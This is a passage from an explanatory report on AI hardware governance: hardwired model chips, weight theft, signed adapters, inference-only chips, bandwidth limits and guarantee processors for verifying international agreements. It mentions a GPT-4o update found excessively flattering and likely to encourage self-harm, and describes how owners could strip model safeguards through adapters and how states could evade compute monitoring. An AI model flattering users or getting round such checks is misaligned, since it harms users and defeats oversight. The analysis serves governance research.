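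Keeping the weights secret inside the chip also requires limiting the model's outputs, because they reveal something about the model. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, adding noise, watching for suspicious patterns of queries and withholding the model's chain of thought. Withholding the chain of thought would remove the text that some safety monitors read. Activations would presumably stay inside the chip too, so a developer who wanted probes or a chain-of-thought monitor would have to build them into the module.

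Banks already keep cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant modules, but those contain fairly simple circuits, while a weight module needs to contain effectively a whole GPU. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against state attackers, and expect a complete module to take several years. They also leave open who would hold the encryption keys, and whoever holds them will largely control the model.

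Even a perfect module could not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. *LLA* (2025), which proposes locking a generative model to an accelerator with a secret key, acknowledges that a well-resourced attacker could use distillation to replace the locked part. A module would therefore protect the exact weights better than it protects the abilities they provide.

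The secure weight module ranks eighth for importance among the agenda's priorities, but the ranking is based on few people's ratings. The researchers invited 30 experts to initial interviews and spoke to five, who helped them list 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop added to the list and rated each project from 1 to 5, and seven others estimated the effort involved. The researchers then converted the ratings to a steeper scale, on which a 4 counts as 10 points and a 5 as 100. The module averaged 35.5 points. With at most 14 ratings per project, changing one person's 5 to a 4 would have lowered the module's average by at least 6.4 points and pushed it out of the top ten, while changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised it to fifth.

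It did much worse on cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The module scored 0.03, compared with 2.29 for the leading proposal, a shared library of security guidance. Workshop participants rated only a short description of a "high-end, tamper-proof secure enclave", before specialists wrote the detailed proposal. The ranking is evidence that a small group of experts wanted much stronger protection for weights, but only weak evidence about whether this design would work.

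### A chip compared with an open-weight file

In *AI baked into silicon*, an essay written soon after Taalas announced the HC1, Falk (2026) compares hardwired chips with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In both cases, the developer cannot monitor use, cut off a user or correct a flaw. Falk sees two differences. A hardwired model is harder to change, though the HC1's adapter memory still allows some changes. People also cannot copy a chip as they would a file, so each person who wants to misuse the model needs a physical chip.

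| What the developer or user can do | Model served online | Open-weight file | Hardwired chip in a device, according to Falk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sees how people use it | Yes | No | No |
| Developer withdraws it | Yes | No | No |
| Developer corrects it | Yes | Only in new copies | Only in new chips |
| User removes its safeguards | Difficult | Easy | Possible through adapter memory |
| User makes more copies | No | Yes | No |

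The first two rows depend on who runs the chip. An operator that serves a hardwired model from a data centre can log prompts and close accounts, just as it could with a model on a GPU. Falk's argument applies to chips in phones, appliances and other devices that customers take home.

A developer can cut off access to a model it serves online, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*), and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions"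 (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). If Anthropic had sold the models in chips, the order could have stopped further sales, but the chips customers already had would have kept working.

A device maker could recover some of this control. Software on a connected device can log requests, filter answers or block the chip. But an owner who replaces the software, or moves the chip to another machine, escapes these controls unless the chip itself enforces them. For example, the chip could refuse to run without a recent signed licence from the developer. It would then need regular contact with the developer, and so would lose much of the privacy and network independence that Falk lists as advantages of these devices.

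The point about copying is correct, but it makes no difference for the HC1, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. It would matter for a model whose developer has never released the weights.

Falk also imagines someone buying a few thousand cheap devices, breaking their safeguards and using them as a portable data centre for disinformation. The threat depends on how fast the devices are. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that its consumer chip would produce 10 to 20 tokens per second with an ordinary laptop processor. At that speed, 3,000 devices would produce at most 60,000 tokens per second, about as many as four HC1 cards. Renting a few servers would be much easier, so the devices would appeal mainly to someone who wanted to avoid a cloud company noticing and stopping the campaign.

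### Adapter memory and signed adapters

Adapter memory makes a hardwired model partly correctable, so Falk's claim that the manufacturer cannot push an update is too strong for a chip like the HC1. The same memory could also let an owner remove the model's safeguards. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI could tamper with all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). Fine-tuning is a common way to tamper with a model, and it is commonly done with an adapter. A chip that accepts any adapter therefore offers much less protection than its fixed weights suggest.

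Falk expects tampering through adapter memory to be harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model, but expects that any successful method would spread. Such tampering may be easy on the HC1, since Taalas advertises adapters as a feature for customers.

A manufacturer could require a digital signature on every adapter:

1. The developer tests an adapter and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret.
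2. Each chip contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.
3. When someone tries to load an adapter, the chip checks the signature and rejects the file if the check fails.

Ordinary processors already work in a similar way. They store instructions called microcode in read-only memory, and *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) notes that the manufacturer can fix errors there only through an update mechanism. Modern processors check that the manufacturer has signed each update, but in 2025 Google researchers found a flaw that let them load their own microcode onto several generations of AMD processors. AMD could fix the flaw with another update, but if a hardwired chip had a faulty signature check in its permanent circuits, an update might not be able to fix it.

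Requiring signatures stops an owner from loading a harmful adapter but doesn't force the owner to load a safety fix. To make a fix compulsory, the chip would have to refuse to run without it, and a chip that is never online would have no way to detect that the fix exists. Signatures also don't protect the original model against prompts that trick it. Honest owners, such as a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records, could no longer load their own adapters unless the developer agreed to review and sign them.

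More rewritable memory would allow larger corrections. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* suggests a hybrid that hardwires 60–70% of the weights and keeps the rest, the attention weights, in SRAM. It estimates that this would preserve 70–80% of the energy savings. An attacker who could write to that memory could also alter far more of the model, so the signature check would matter even more.

### Stealing weights from metal

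Hardwiring a model makes its weights harder to steal remotely from a deployed system. On a GPU server, the weights are stored in a file that an intruder with enough access can copy over the network. A hardwired chip doesn't need to hold the weights in a form that software can read, although the manufacturer would have to make sure that no testing function exposed them.

However, the developer still has the original file and now has to share its contents. The mask designs contain the weights, so the companies that prepare the design, make the masks and run the factory may all have enough information to reconstruct the model. A thief who cannot break into the developer's network might try to break into one of these companies' networks instead.

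Someone who has the chip can also try to recover the weights by physically examining it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from finished hardware. The work can require equipment worth millions of dollars, usually destroys the chip and needs several samples for a perfect result. Software still makes errors that people have to correct. Most published work covers older chips, made on 180- to 28-nanometre processes, and only four papers deal with processes of 22 nanometres or below. Public research therefore provides little direct evidence about how hard the 6-nanometre HC1 would be to read. *SoK* also notes that these techniques are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain checks, so the best-equipped laboratories may be well ahead of published academic work.

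Physical inspection has worked on fixed memory in a commercial processor. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* reports three blocks of read-only memory that held 30 kilobytes each. The HC1's weights take up at least 3 GB, more than 30,000 times as much as the three blocks combined. But a thief might not need a perfect copy, because a neural network can often tolerate small errors in its weights.

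*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that extracting a model would cost about $2,000 from ordinary software and more than $50,000 from its proposed 28-nanometre chip. The second figure looks low. The paper also estimates that the work would take three to six months and that a suitable laboratory costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day, so $50,000 would pay for ten days at most. Three months of continuous use would cost at least $450,000. Even that is a small sum to a government that wants a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the paper recommends additional protection for such models. It also warns that fixed weights produce repeatable patterns in a chip's power use, which might reveal the weights over time, and estimates that countermeasures would add 10–20% to the chip's area and power.

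A hardwired chip cannot erase its weights in response to an attack, as a secure weight module could, because the pattern remains in the metal when the power is off and after the owner throws the device away. If the devices were on general sale, a thief could also buy as many samples as they could afford. A single successful extraction would produce an ordinary file that anyone could copy, fine-tune and run on other hardware, and that model would then lose the advantage Falk sees in chips over files.

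Distillation may be even easier. *SecureInfer* (2025) warns that attackers can approximate a model on a device by observing its outputs. A single HC1 running continuously could produce almost 1.5 billion tokens of training data a day, and only the chip's owner would see the queries.

### Testing before manufacture and recall afterwards

Falk concludes that a model must be thoroughly tested for safety before it goes into millions of chips, but acknowledges that current tests are far from comprehensive. Some flaws appear only once a model is in use. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outside evaluators found OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering and likely to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model with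 more than three million downloads a month.

For open-weight models, Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which a developer gives limited access and watches for problems before releasing the weights. A chip maker could do much the same by serving the exact rounded weights from GPUs for several months before ordering masks. The delay would cancel much of the benefit of the two-month turnaround Taalas promises.

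The tests should also match what an owner will be able to do. If the chip accepts any adapter, testers should try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, as they would with an open-weight model. If it accepts only signed adapters, they can focus on prompts but should assume the attacker has unlimited attempts and has switched off every outside filter.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues report that filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data can give fairly durable protection, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering does less to prevent toxic language or to make a model refuse harmful requests. Where it works, it suits hardwired chips well, because an attacker cannot unlock knowledge that the model never learned, and a small adapter has limited capacity to add it.

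If a serious flaw emerges later, a manufacturer can stop sales and offer replacements. A chip recall is slow and incomplete, but if 60% of owners return their devices, 60% of the working copies are gone. An open-weight file is harder to withdraw because even if most people delete it, anyone can still get a copy from the rest. Manufacturers can also keep records of how many chips they made and where they sent them. They may not learn of the flaw, though, because they cannot see how people use the model.

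### Exporting a fixed model

Falk later added that hardwired chips could let one country sell AI to another without giving away too much power. A government might buy a million chips with a model suited to its language and culture, and use them for administration or health care. The seller could not switch them off, and the buyer could not use them to run a different model, such as one built for military use.

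The June 2026 order shows why buyers would want their own chips. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost access because of a decision in Washington, while one with the model in its own chips could have kept using it. The seller's government gives up the power to cut off access when the chips leave the country. Before export, it has to decide whether it will still be acceptable for a future government or a second-hand buyer to use the model years later.

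Restricting a chip to one model limits its uses less than Falk suggests. A general language model that drafts health-service letters can also draft military documents, and adapters could specialise it further if the chip accepted them. Hardwired chips could also take over routine work from the buyer's GPUs, freeing those GPUs to train new models. Falk raises this possibility for China but doubts it would matter much, since the chips would soon be outdated. It would matter more for steady administrative work, where an old model may be good enough.

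An exporter also has to consider that the buyer may be a state able to read the model's weights from the chips. If the weights are already public, this adds no risk. If they are secret, the exporter should treat the sale as a possible transfer of the weights, which would let the buyer modify the model and run it on any suitable hardware.

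## Inference-only chips as proof that no large model is being trained

Governments that agreed to stop training more powerful models would probably still want to run the ones they have. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so an inspector who finds 10,000 GPUs in a rival's data centre cannot tell from the hardware which they are being used for. A government that says it is only running models therefore has to prove it.

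Much of the work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available methods, assuming that a well-funded government might try to cheat. One of its proposals is an inference-only chip, which can run models but is too inefficient to be useful for training them. If a data centre contained only these chips, inspectors could rule out a large training run without seeing the centre's code, model weights or user data.

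### Chips made deliberately bad at training

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimate that developing them would take one to four years. Elsewhere in their report, they give a more cautious estimate of two years or more, not counting mass production. The chips could play a key role only if they made up a substantial share of all AI computing, because inspectors would have to check every flexible chip in some other way.

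The report gives Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as examples of existing hardware specialized for inference. Their designers wanted fast inference, however, and had no reason to obstruct training. Scher and Thiergart warn that engineers could probably repurpose some inference chips for training without much effort, and cite a 2023 blog post that describes doing so with Inferentia. Amazon sells a separate chip, Trainium, for training, but the division between the two products is at least partly commercial. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances* describes a single software kit that supports both chips and works with standard frameworks such as PyTorch.

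MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, says that Etched's Sohu and Groq's chips would probably be inefficient at the main phase of training, "if they work at all", but that a determined state might use them anyway. Sohu is a weaker example now, because the systems Etched announced in June 2026 run more than transformers.

Scher and Thiergart concede that a chip that reliably stops a state from training may be extremely difficult or impossible to make. The state could run the operations the chip lacks on other chips or approximate them, and future training methods might be designed around the restriction. They are more hopeful about domestic regulation, because companies have fewer resources than states, mostly obey the law and employ people who might report a violation.

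### What training needs beyond inference

During inference, a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and passes on the result, y = Wx. The chip can then discard x. Training adds several steps:

1. The chip runs the model on a batch of text, as in inference, but keeps the input to every layer.
2. It compares the model's predictions with the real text and calculates a single number for the error, called the loss.
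3. It works backwards from the last layer to the first. At each layer it has a list g, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each output. It multiplies g by the stored x to get the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. It also multiplies g by W with rows and columns swapped, and hands the result to the layer before.
4. If several groups of chips are sharing the work, they average their gradients.
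5. The chip changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

Suppose a model with one weight, w = 3, receives an input of 2 and outputs 3 × 2 = 6, but the correct answer is 10. If the loss is half the square of the error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, g, is 6 − 10 = −4, and the gradient for the weight is −4 × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, and the output rises to 7.6. The chip needed the original input to calculate the gradient, and it had to overwrite the weight.

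Training therefore places four demands on hardware that inference places only in part or not at all. The first is memory. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B passes 4,096 numbers into each of its 32 layers. Storing these inputs for a single training text of 8,192 tokens takes about 2.1 GB at 16 bits per number, and real training keeps other intermediate results too. The optimizer, the software that calculates how far to move each weight, also keeps its own records. In a common arrangement, weights, gradients and optimizer records together take 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes for inference at 16 bits. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 1,120 GB instead of 140 GB.

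To train a large model, a chip must also be able to perform the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and includes some operations that inference never uses. Its weights must be writable, and the chips in a large run need fast links to exchange gradients at every step.

### Grading the chips

The table shows how well each of the three kinds of specialised chip meets these requirements. The grades are inferences from the published designs, since nobody appears to have tested how well the chips prevent training.

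| Requirement | Programmable inference chip (Inferentia, Jalapeño) | Transformer-only chip (the original Sohu) | Hardwired chip (HC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for stored activations | Usually enough | Probably enough | Less than 1 GB |
| Backward pass | Possible with new software | Uncertain, as the circuits may lack some operations | Not through the fixed weights |
| Writable weights | Yes | Yes | Adapters only |
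| Fast links between chips | Usually, to serve large models | Probably, for the same reason | Modest links are enough |
| Value as proof | Weak | Moderate at best | Strong for the built-in model |

Labeling a chip as an inference chip does little to guarantee that it can't be used for training. Jalapeño, for example, is programmable and has plenty of memory, so a state that owned many of these chips could probably train models on them, though less efficiently. A government willing to break a treaty might accept that loss of efficiency.

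Groq's design is a more serious obstacle to training because each chip holds only about 230 megabytes. At 16 bytes per weight, training a 70-billion-weight model would fill almost 4,900 chips before counting activations. An operator can save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them later, or by moving some data to ordinary servers. Either method would slow training but not prevent it.

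The hardwired chip comes closest to what Scher and Thiergart want, although nobody designed it for arms control. Its main weights cannot change. In the gpt-oss design described earlier, the wiring routes each input to the right region for the forward pass, and the backward pass would need different wiring. An owner could still use the chip to help train another model, for instance by having it generate training text.

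An inspector would have to confirm that a supposedly hardwired chip really is one. Test prompts can show that it runs the declared model, but not that it lacks other functions. Taking sample chips apart would be more convincing, but the owner of a secret model would object because doing so might reveal the weights.

### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart are more confident about a method that works with chips already in use. An operator would divide its chips into "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything outside. A pod could still answer users, because prompts and answers are small, but it could not exchange gradients with other pods quickly enough for large-scale training. Inspectors would check the cables and switches in person and through cameras. They rate this method as highly feasible, within one year according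 to the report's overview and within two years according to its detailed discussion.

A model with 70 billion weights illustrates the difference in scale:

- Gradients at 16 bits: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB per training step
- Answers: 100,000 tokens per second × 4 bytes = 0.4 MB per second
- Time to send one gradient at that rate: 140 GB ÷ 0.4 MB per second = 350,000 seconds, or about four days

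A limit of 0.4 MB per second would therefore let the pod produce 100,000 tokens per second, but two pods training together would have to wait four days after each step. A full training run can take more than 100,000 steps.

Scher and Thiergart do a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained at about one step every six seconds. Ordinary training would require each pod to send 131 GB per second, about 1.5 million times the 85 KB per second that inference needs at most. They then assume that someone cheating could compress gradients 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often, which would still require 13.1 MB per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit (0.125 MB) per second in each direction, which would slow such training about 100-fold.

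Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) have since used compression to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. That ratio appears to be relative to 32-bit numbers, so the saving is about 73-fold compared with the 16-bit gradients in the example. An update for the 70-billion-weight model would shrink from 140 GB to about 1.9 GB. The table shows how long it would take to send the updates for 110,000 steps, which the Covenant-72B run had reached by its late stages.

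| Method | Limit of 0.4 MB per second | Limit of 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, every step | 4 days per exchange, 1,200 years in total | 13 days per exchange, 3,900 years in total |
| Compressed, every 30 steps | 80 minutes per exchange, 200 days in total | 4.3 hours per exchange, 650 days in total |

These times cover only sending, so actual training would take longer. But compression shortens an impractically long delay to one that a patient government might tolerate, especially at the looser limit. A regulator could respond by tightening the limit, because text compresses well too. Four bytes per token is generous, and Scher and Thiergart expect that less than one bit per token would often be enough.

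Other recent methods still need connections much faster than the proposed limit of 1 megabit per second. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) reports that chips can stay busy more than 97% of the time on links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. In *SPICE* (2026), training speed hardly changes as the links slow from 10 gigabits to 1 gigabit per second. Those links are 100 to 10,000 times faster than the limit. An agreement that only restricted chips to ordinary office networking speeds would therefore achieve very little, but a limit of 1 megabit per second would still be a serious obstacle.

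Pods could also divide a model by layers and exchange activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that under their limit, a fairly narrow model could process only 12.5 tokens per second this way. A further 100-fold compression would raise that to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

The limit also creates problems for honest operators. Loading Llama 3.1 405B through a link of 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores full speed from time to time, such as once every 48 hours. But at a full speed of 400 gigabits per second, a pod could send a complete 140 GB gradient in about three seconds. Allowing only incoming data during these periods would let an operator load a model but not send gradients out. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden radio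 links, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks them. Services that generate images or video might need exemptions from the limit.

Bandwidth limits have attracted more interest than inference-only chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or delay. The comparison has no category for inference-only chips, even though Scher and Thiergart's report is one of the eight. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a related control, a limit on the size of training clusters that would still allow inference and smaller training runs.

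A bandwidth limit in the network equipment is easy to adjust as training methods change, but a government that abandoned the agreement could remove it just as easily. A chip that cannot train would remain unable to train after the inspectors left. The two methods could be combined, with hardwired chips serving established models and bandwidth limits covering the remaining programmable chips.

Neither method helps with chips that inspectors never see. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement do, because small facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

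### When inference is most of the work

A ban on large training runs is based on the assumptions that dangerous capabilities come from training and that inspectors can tell training from inference. Both assumptions are harder to rely on with reinforcement learning, the method that trains reasoning models on their own best answers. Generating those answers is inference, and it can take up much of the chips' working time. A state could generate the answers openly on its declared inference chips and update the weights on a much smaller number of undeclared chips.

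The updates are also becoming easier to send. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that each worker's update for a 7-billion-weight model shrank from 30.46 GB to 2.39 GB. Sending the smaller update at 1 megabit per second would still take more than five hours, so a strict bandwidth limit would slow this kind of training but might not prevent it.

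Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that producing high-quality synthetic data through inference might one day take most of the compute used in training. Limits on gradient computation would then leave most of that compute unrestricted. Hardwired chips are well suited to producing such data cheaply. At Taalas's reported speed, about 750 HC1 cards could generate 1.1 trillion tokens in a day, as many as Lidin and colleagues used to train their model. Text from a small 2024 model would be poor training data for a leading model, but text from a hardwired frontier model would be more useful. Hardwired chips are less suited to reinforcement learning, because the model being trained keeps changing and the chip could incorporate those changes only through adapters.

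Some training methods need little beyond inference, so a chip that blocks the usual backward pass would not block every way of improving a model.

Inference can advance AI even if nobody trains on its output, because cheap inference lets a model reason for longer and models can do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests applying classifiers to all prompts, tool use and answers when a model is capable of research that an agreement forbids. Because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be highly confident that no forbidden research was happening. This monitoring would also remove much of the appeal of an inference-only chip, which was that inspectors would not need to examine its users' data.

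### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for MIRI. The United States and China would lead it, and it could last for decades. The draft uses the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a rough measure of danger:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
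|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Running existing models | Allowed, on monitored chips above a certain cluster size |

The draft lets countries keep their existing chips. Within 120 days, they would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely.

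At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access. They could also use cameras and the chips' security features, measure power and network traffic, and re-run declared work. A technical body could restrict the chips' speed, their numerical precision or the bandwidth between them. If it could not establish that a group of chips was obeying the rules, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues accept this much supervision because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI, including the existing versions of ChatGPT.

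The pods in Scher and Thiergart's example would be too large for these thresholds. According to the draft, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A pod of 128 could do it in about three months without exchanging data with another pod. A bandwidth limit would therefore have to come with smaller pods or other checks on what each pod was doing. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training across many small sites could evade even the threshold of 16, and recommends a limit on memory as well.

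The draft's definition of an AI chip covers inference as well as training, and its monitoring rules make no exception for chips that cannot train. At the speed Taalas reports, an HC1 performs about 272 trillion operations per second, so on a simple count, 59 cards would exceed the threshold. Six HC1 servers would then be subject to the same declaration and inspection rules as a small GPU cluster, although they could not train a large model. The draft lets the technical body use lighter checks depending on how likely the chips are to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is. Because the HC1 is plainly an AI chip, lighter checks for these servers would probably require an amendment letting the body also consider whether a chip can train.

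The rules on inference may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that it was not clear that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. They acknowledge that controls would also have to cover inference once models could automate much of AI research. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so the parties to an agreement signed now would have to decide which existing models were safe to keep running, and hardwired chips would make that decision harder to reverse.

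A long halt would still remove the main commercial objection to hardwiring, which is that new models soon make the old one obsolete. If nobody could train a better model, a chip with a good existing one might stay useful until it wore out. But the draft could prevent anyone from designing that chip. It restricts research into more efficient AI chips, because they would make secret data centres easier to hide, and has no exemption for chips that can only run models. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, list inference-only chips among the technologies that need work well before an agreement is signed.

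## Checking what a chip has run: flexible guarantees and re-execution

An inspector who finds only inference-only chips in a data centre knows that the operator cannot train models on them. If the chips are more flexible, the inspector has to find out what the operator ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits this job in two. Inspectors need to confirm that the work an operator declares happened as described, and that the operator's chips did no other work.

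Researchers have proposed two main ways to check what a chip has run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees put a trusted device next to each chip to monitor it. Re-execution repeats a sample of the declared work on a machine the inspector trusts, without modifying the chip.

### The guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let a chip's owner prove how they used it without revealing their code or data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for the British government research funder ARIA, describes how one could be engineered. The design has two main parts. The first is a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that checks the AI chip's activity against agreed rules. The second is a secure enclosure around the processor and the chip, which reveals tampering or responds to it.

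In the most robust version, all data and instructions enter and leave the AI chip through an "interlock" that the guarantee processor can observe. A check would work roughly like this:

1. The owner's software declares each operation, such as the multiplication of two matrices, as it sends the operation to the chip.
2. The guarantee processor logs the declaration and observes the data passing through the interlock.
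3. It recalculates a random part of the result and compares this with the AI chip's answer.
4. It assembles the log into a map of the whole computation and tests that against a rule, such as a limit on total operations.
5. It signs a certificate that the work met the rule. The owner can show the certificate to an inspector and keep everything else private.

The guarantee processor can be small because it only does spot checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 main processing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, which is about 0.5% of the GPU's capacity.

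To count operations across a cluster, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, because a single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The work took 3,000 operations, but if each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Even with a million chips, the list of separate counts takes up only about 30 megabytes.

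The guarantees are flexible because the rules can change after installation. The processor accepts an update only if enough of the designated parties have signed it, such as five of seven governments. An owner might decline to install a stricter rule, so the chip could also require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest version of the rules it may run. With three-month licences, an owner could put off an update for up to three months.

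### Four ways to attach it

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions to an AI chip.

| Option | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in hardware | The chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Takes years for each type of chip and cannot help existing ones |
| Retrofitted hardware | A device in a spare slot, or a new network card | Works with existing chips | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
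| Firmware | Low-level code on processors the chip already has | Quick, and runs inside the chip | Needs the manufacturer's help, and outsiders cannot easily audit it |
| Software | Code in a protected area of the server's main processor | Quickest | The owner can choose to run other software |

They estimate that adding built-in hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take about four to eight years.

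Petrie and Aarne therefore favour a modified network card, the component that connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. It already handles data moving between servers, and some operators install their own. They propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with deployment in two to four years if the card works easily with current hardware. They aimed for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEGs as needing research and development.

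### Protecting the device from its owner

The chip's owner physically holds the guarantee processor and may want to defeat it. If inspectors visit regularly, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because it only has to show that someone opened it. A promise about future use needs more protection. The enclosure would have to disable the AI chip, perhaps with a voltage surge or a small charge of reactive material on the chip's surface, before an intruder could bypass the guarantee processor.

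AI chips are difficult to seal. A Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. Chips also fail. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but someone will need to open it for repairs more often, and each repair is an opportunity to tamper.

Petrie and Aarne expect that governments can probably break the best enclosures available today, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a large violation needs many chips. Ansari argues that even a capable state could not realistically open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacturing, which would affect every copy of the chip.

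### Declaring work and repeating a sample

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs after the fact. As Ansari summarises it, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights and record its hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. Inspectors would later collect the records from a sample of chips. The developer would have to supply the data and code that lead from one snapshot to the next, and the inspectors would rerun parts of the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Shavit considered a purely mathematical proof too expensive at this scale.

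Baker and colleagues extend the idea to inference. The operator declares its models, prompts and answers, and inspectors rerun a random selection. If 1% of the declared answers are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% are false, the probability falls to 26%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones, and Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months.

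An operator could also declare more work than its chips did. It might claim to have run a job ten times when it ran it once, or submit code padded with calculations that the chips never performed, and use the freed time for something else. Inspectors can look for duplicate jobs and ask for the model's internal activations as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest of these tricks to detect.

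### Compute accounting

Rerunning declared work cannot reveal work that nobody declared. For that, inspectors can use compute accounting: they measure how much computing a data centre did and check that the declared work explains nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues' simplest version counts chip-hours, the number of active chips multiplied by the hours they ran:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

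Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 701,000 chip-hours, or 97% of the total. If the operator's engineers secretly reached 50%, the run took only 561,000 chip-hours, which leaves 22% of the total for other work. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume the operator is efficient, and offer technical help to honest operators who are inefficient.

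Cloud companies already hold some of the necessary records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes adding up each customer's computing from allocation logs, bills and usage data. A customer could still split a large job between several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share information.

A power meter does not depend on the operator's records, and inspectors can install one outside the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much it would tell them. Their model is

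power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The operator influences the energy per operation through the chip's voltage and the precision and values of the numbers, so the same power reading can come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones. On NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, power readings alone could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. For example, if declared 16-bit work fills half the period, hidden 8-bit work running twice as fast in the other half can complete as many operations as a full period of 16-bit work.

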